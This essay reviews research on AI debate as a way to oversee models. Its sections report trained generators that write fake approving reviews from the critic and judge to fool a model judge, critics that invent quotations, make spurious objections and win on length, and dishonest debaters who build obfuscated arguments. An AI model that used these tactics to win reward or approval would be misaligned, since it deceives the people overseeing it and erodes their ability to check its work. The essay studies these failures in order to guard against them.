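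The generator and the critic split the reward according to the judge's votes on whether the final answer is right, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly. In another comparison, they removed the critic and had the judge read only the solution.

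| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 percent, but they concede that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

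The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without one it fell as training went on, even as the judge's approval kept rising. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

To see what was happening to the judge, Kenton and colleagues tracked how closely its verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

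MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the earlier example, the judge's approval rose from 65 to 75 percent because it accepted more wrong answers, and its MCC fell from 0.68 to 0.47. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure.

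Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily throughout training. With one, it stayed stable for much longer.

Debate training had an earlier success on an easier task. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about QuALITY's long stories, after earlier training at Anthropic had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. A model judge that saw only quotations from the story became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, the other set-ups they tested brought no such improvement. The debaters in the successful set-up could help the judge just by showing it lines from a story it hadn't read, whereas Kenton and colleagues' judge could already see the whole problem and solution.

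### What the generator learned to write

In one problem from Kenton and colleagues' study, a boss gives a secretary nine letters during the day, numbered in the order they arrive, and puts each on top of the pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and finishes letter 8 before lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters?

A generator trained without a critic gave the answer 2⁷ = 128, because each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not. This neat argument is wrong because it assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The boss might deliver letter 9 later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it already. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be missing from it, and adding up the cases gives 704.

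The solution then continued with approving remarks attributed to the critic and the judge, such as "Logic is clean" and "Simple & correct", although this version of the training had no critic. The real judge called the reasoning sound and accepted the answer. Kenton and colleagues found such impersonation in about 90 percent of solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A human reader would probably be suspicious of a solution that contained its own favourable reviews, but might well accept the count of 128.

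With a critic in the game, the generator didn't pick up these habits, although it still took shortcuts. In one problem, it tried to find the minimum of an expression by setting a quantity to the lowest value that a necessary condition allowed. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that no positive numbers give that value, and the judge ruled against the solution. The generator's answer of about 15.86 was so close to the true minimum of about 15.97 that a reader couldn't have caught the mistake by checking whether the answer looked reasonable.

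Two remedies that didn't use an opponent made things worse. The first was to show the judge two solutions and ask which was better, in the hope that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The generator learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's preference depended on things besides correctness. This raises a concern for inference to the best explanation, which also compares rivals. The second remedy was to make the generator write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

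Kenton and colleagues also noticed that what a model learns from pleasing a judge carries over to new problems better than what it learns from an answer key. When models were trained without an answer key, their reward on new problems stayed much closer to their reward on the training problems. They suggest that a judge's weak spots are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable questions in a large training set could affect a model's answers to every question.

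### Winning by length

These results depended on a word limit for the critic. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post that in early runs without a limit, the critic's texts grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. They blame the judge's bias towards wordy arguments. A long critique might be some evidence of a serious error if critics wrote more when they had found more, but not if the critic writes at length about every solution.

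Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalized any excess. Training was stable at all three limits. A limit stops the critic from padding a bad objection, but it may also keep the critic from explaining a good one clearly, since a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default produce debaters that exploit the judge.

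The limit didn't make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, whichever instructions it had, because conceding earned no reward. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, though these seldom won a majority of the votes. It also used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw.

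Kenton and colleagues don't mind this much, because after training they keep only the generator's first answer. The critic puts pressure on the generator by arguing its side whether or not that side is right. That is reasonable for a developer, but the person who later asks the model a question gets one AI's answer with no opponent, which is a consultancy again. The answer is more likely to be right than it would have been without debate. But Kenton and colleagues measured only final answers, and a model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, so we don't know whether the explanation is any better.

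The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The judge often accepted these claims, even though it could check them against the solution. When the generator was given a rebuttal, accuracy rose to nearly that of the ordinary judge without one. The judge also focused more on the mathematics, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations.

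This experiment can't show whether the judge's weakness matters in itself or only relative to the generator, since weakening the judge also widens the gap between them. Wang tried to separate the two effects by comparing judges in training without a critic. One judge had a larger lead over the model it was judging than another did, but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model learned to fool that judge 3.5 times sooner. This suggests the judge's own quality matters more, but nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as strong as the models they judged, so the result may not apply to a judge that is falling behind the model.

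Training to win can also override an instruction to lie. Kenton and colleagues told some generators to give convincing wrong answers. Early in training, one of them revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Later in training they solved the problems, and their accuracy peaked about as high as usual. Correct solutions were evidently more persuasive, even to the judge that had no critic to help it. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training.

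Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar experiment. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on. A generator can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 98 percent of wrong solutions and 90 percent of right ones. Someone reading the debate to find out whether a particular solution is correct would nearly always see it rejected, and the rejection would be very weak evidence that the solution is wrong, with a likelihood ratio of 1.09. But the generator wins five times as often with a right solution as with a wrong one (10 percent of the time against 2), so training still pushes it towards right answers.

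Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because Wells and colleagues used easier problems. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve and judge most of them, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. This may explain part of the difference, but Kenton and colleagues' own critic also dominated the game until they limited its words, so the details of the rules could matter more than problem difficulty.

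### When a critic helps

A critic is useful only if it gives the judge information the judge lacks and the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any of the models. A stronger model proposes an answer, and a critic (the same model in another role) agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

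The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, on a score that weights recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones equally. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
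| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the last two figures are within the range of chance. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better at classifying answers than a judge that saw only the answer. In the other two it was no better, so it could not help. Once a critic appeared, the judges in those two pairings also stopped running through the program themselves and instead summarized what each side had said.

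Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must classify answers better than the judge, and that the judge must also treat the critic's statements as claims to check. The experiment can't show how much each condition matters, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add a mathematics task and say that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability. This may be the same finding in other words, since a judge has to be fairly capable to check anything.

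Where debate worked, it did so mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and verdicts with and without the later exchanges agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time. For someone who only wants a verdict, one independent critique is therefore about as good as a debate and takes much less work. On programs, giving the proposer's side a second advocate didn't match the benefit, so the improvement didn't come simply from giving the judge more to read.

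These critics were not rewarded for disagreeing, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. A trained critic might know just as much and still be harder to learn from. Kenton and colleagues found a related obstacle when they used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a frozen generator. Critics that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do it well, but those that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its votes were too erratic to learn from.

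It's also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop. Selecting the best critiques as well made almost no difference. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't train alongside the generator did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments covered only 28 questions, and selecting among existing answers can't teach a generator new ways to get past a fixed critic, as many steps of training can. Its results are therefore only weak evidence so far against training the critic.

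### From model judges to people

All the judges in this training were language models. Kenton and colleagues chose a model partly because people are too slow when a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. They expect people to write the debate rules and audit the results instead.

None of these experiments shows what a critic would learn to say to a person. People share some of the judge's weaknesses, such as a liking for wordy and assertive answers. Capital letters and invented reviews would probably work less well on them, and a critic trained to persuade people would presumably find something that worked better. The human judges who did well with debate read debaters that nobody had trained to persuade them, so their accuracy may be higher than it would be after such training. To test this directly, researchers could train debaters on the verdicts of people with limited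 time, then have other people judge debates from before and after the training, as Wen and colleagues did for single answers.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Experiments with human judges revealed one serious problem for debate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of a judge, under rules that let the debaters break an argument into smaller and smaller parts. They had hoped that the honest debater could always lead the judge to the faulty part, but the dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, without either knowing where. They call these obfuscated arguments.

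Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none by picking a suitable number X and saying that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The opponent knows that one of these statements must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which. If the opponent picks one to dispute, the dishonest debater splits its range in two and makes the same claim about each part.

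A judge might see through this trick, because the honest debater can explain that finding factors is hard. The physics arguments were harder to deal with. Barnes and Christiano describe how to make them. The debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and is about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues both that the claim is true and that it supports the answer. After doing this many times, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough false premises to prove almost anything. Unlike an ordinary liar, the debater doesn't need to know which steps are false, so even a perfectly honest cross-examination might not reveal them.

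Checking individual steps hardly helps a judge, because local coherence is almost no evidence that an argument's conclusion is true. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and exactly one is false, so its local coherence is almost perfect. A judge who checks a step at random will find it sound 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for a completely sound argument. Finding a sound step therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.995 = 1.005 in favour of the argument. If the judge checks 20 different steps and all are sound, the ratio is still only 1.11.

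An honest opponent can't help the judge much either, because it can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge is 99 percent sure of each of 200 steps, and errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 13 percent. So a judge who dismisses long arguments on these grounds will throw out good ones too. Barnes and Christiano drew up trees of honest argument in which the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a single small claim to favour the right side, which they thought was probably asking too much.

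When a debater steers the judge towards a mistake that people reliably make, the opponent can at least point to the error. In an obfuscated argument, nobody can find the error, even though the judge might recognize it at once if someone pointed it out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for errors, or if its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

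### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea of robust arguments. In its protocol, one AI, the prover, makes an argument. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that the estimator's probability favours its answer.
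2. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller claims that would settle it. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the larger claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from those probabilities makes each smaller claim true or false, and the protocol works out whether the larger claim would then hold. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's reward is the reverse.
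5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim, with higher stakes each round.
6. When a claim is small enough for a person to judge, the human verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, all of which must be true for the original to hold, and neither AI can tell which one is false. In the older kind of debate, the opponent must pick one to dispute and has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the false one. If the claims are split this way three times, the chance of reaching the flaw is 1 in 1,000.

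In the new protocol, the estimator can say that each of the ten smaller claims is 90 percent likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which is consistent with its view that the larger claim is false. The prover can then choose any of the ten and say that 90 percent is too low. If a person judges that claim next, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. Its average gain can be positive only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with not too much more computing power than the prover can always find probabilities that keep the prover's average gain small.

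The honest prover's job is now harder because the estimator can attack a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only when its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most studies find that a drug works. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that it does. The majority disappears if two of those 8 are wrong. If we knew that exactly two were wrong, but not which two, each would have a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly be gone, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of failing. In a chain of 12 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 12, so a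 1 percent chance of error in each step could give the conclusion a 12 percent chance of failing.

The protocol rejects a true answer if every argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't tell such arguments from obfuscated ones. They add that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments. That seems right for evidence about a drug, but a long mathematical proof can be correct even though an error in any one step would invalidate it.

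The guarantee is also expensive. In the worst case, each additional smaller claim in a round multiplies the estimator's computing cost by about eight. For 12 claims, that factor is 8¹², or roughly 69 billion. This is awkward because arguments tend to be stable when they rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, and those are the ones with many parts. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with depth, to 1/ρ^(d + 1) for *d* levels of splitting. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 of the final stake, and the estimator's errors have to be smaller still for the reward to tell honest provers from dishonest ones. (The main theorem in an earlier version had an error, which came from defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.)

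Under this protocol, the human judge rules only on one small claim at the end and never has to decide whether a long argument is coherent. The protocol tests coherence by comparing the estimator's probabilities at one level with those at the next, so a fluent argument has no advantage over a clumsy one with the same parts. The theory still assumes that the human verdict on the small claim is right.

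Nobody has yet shown that models can learn to play this game well. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it with small Llama models on the QuALITY stories, using larger language models for the final verdicts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover barely changed during training. It often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to scale. But their main model had only 1 billion parameters, their debates were shallow, and they never tested obfuscated arguments, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol would stop such arguments. A fairer test would start with a model that can already divide a claim into relevant parts, and would plant flaws in known places to see whether a dishonest prover could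 exploit them.
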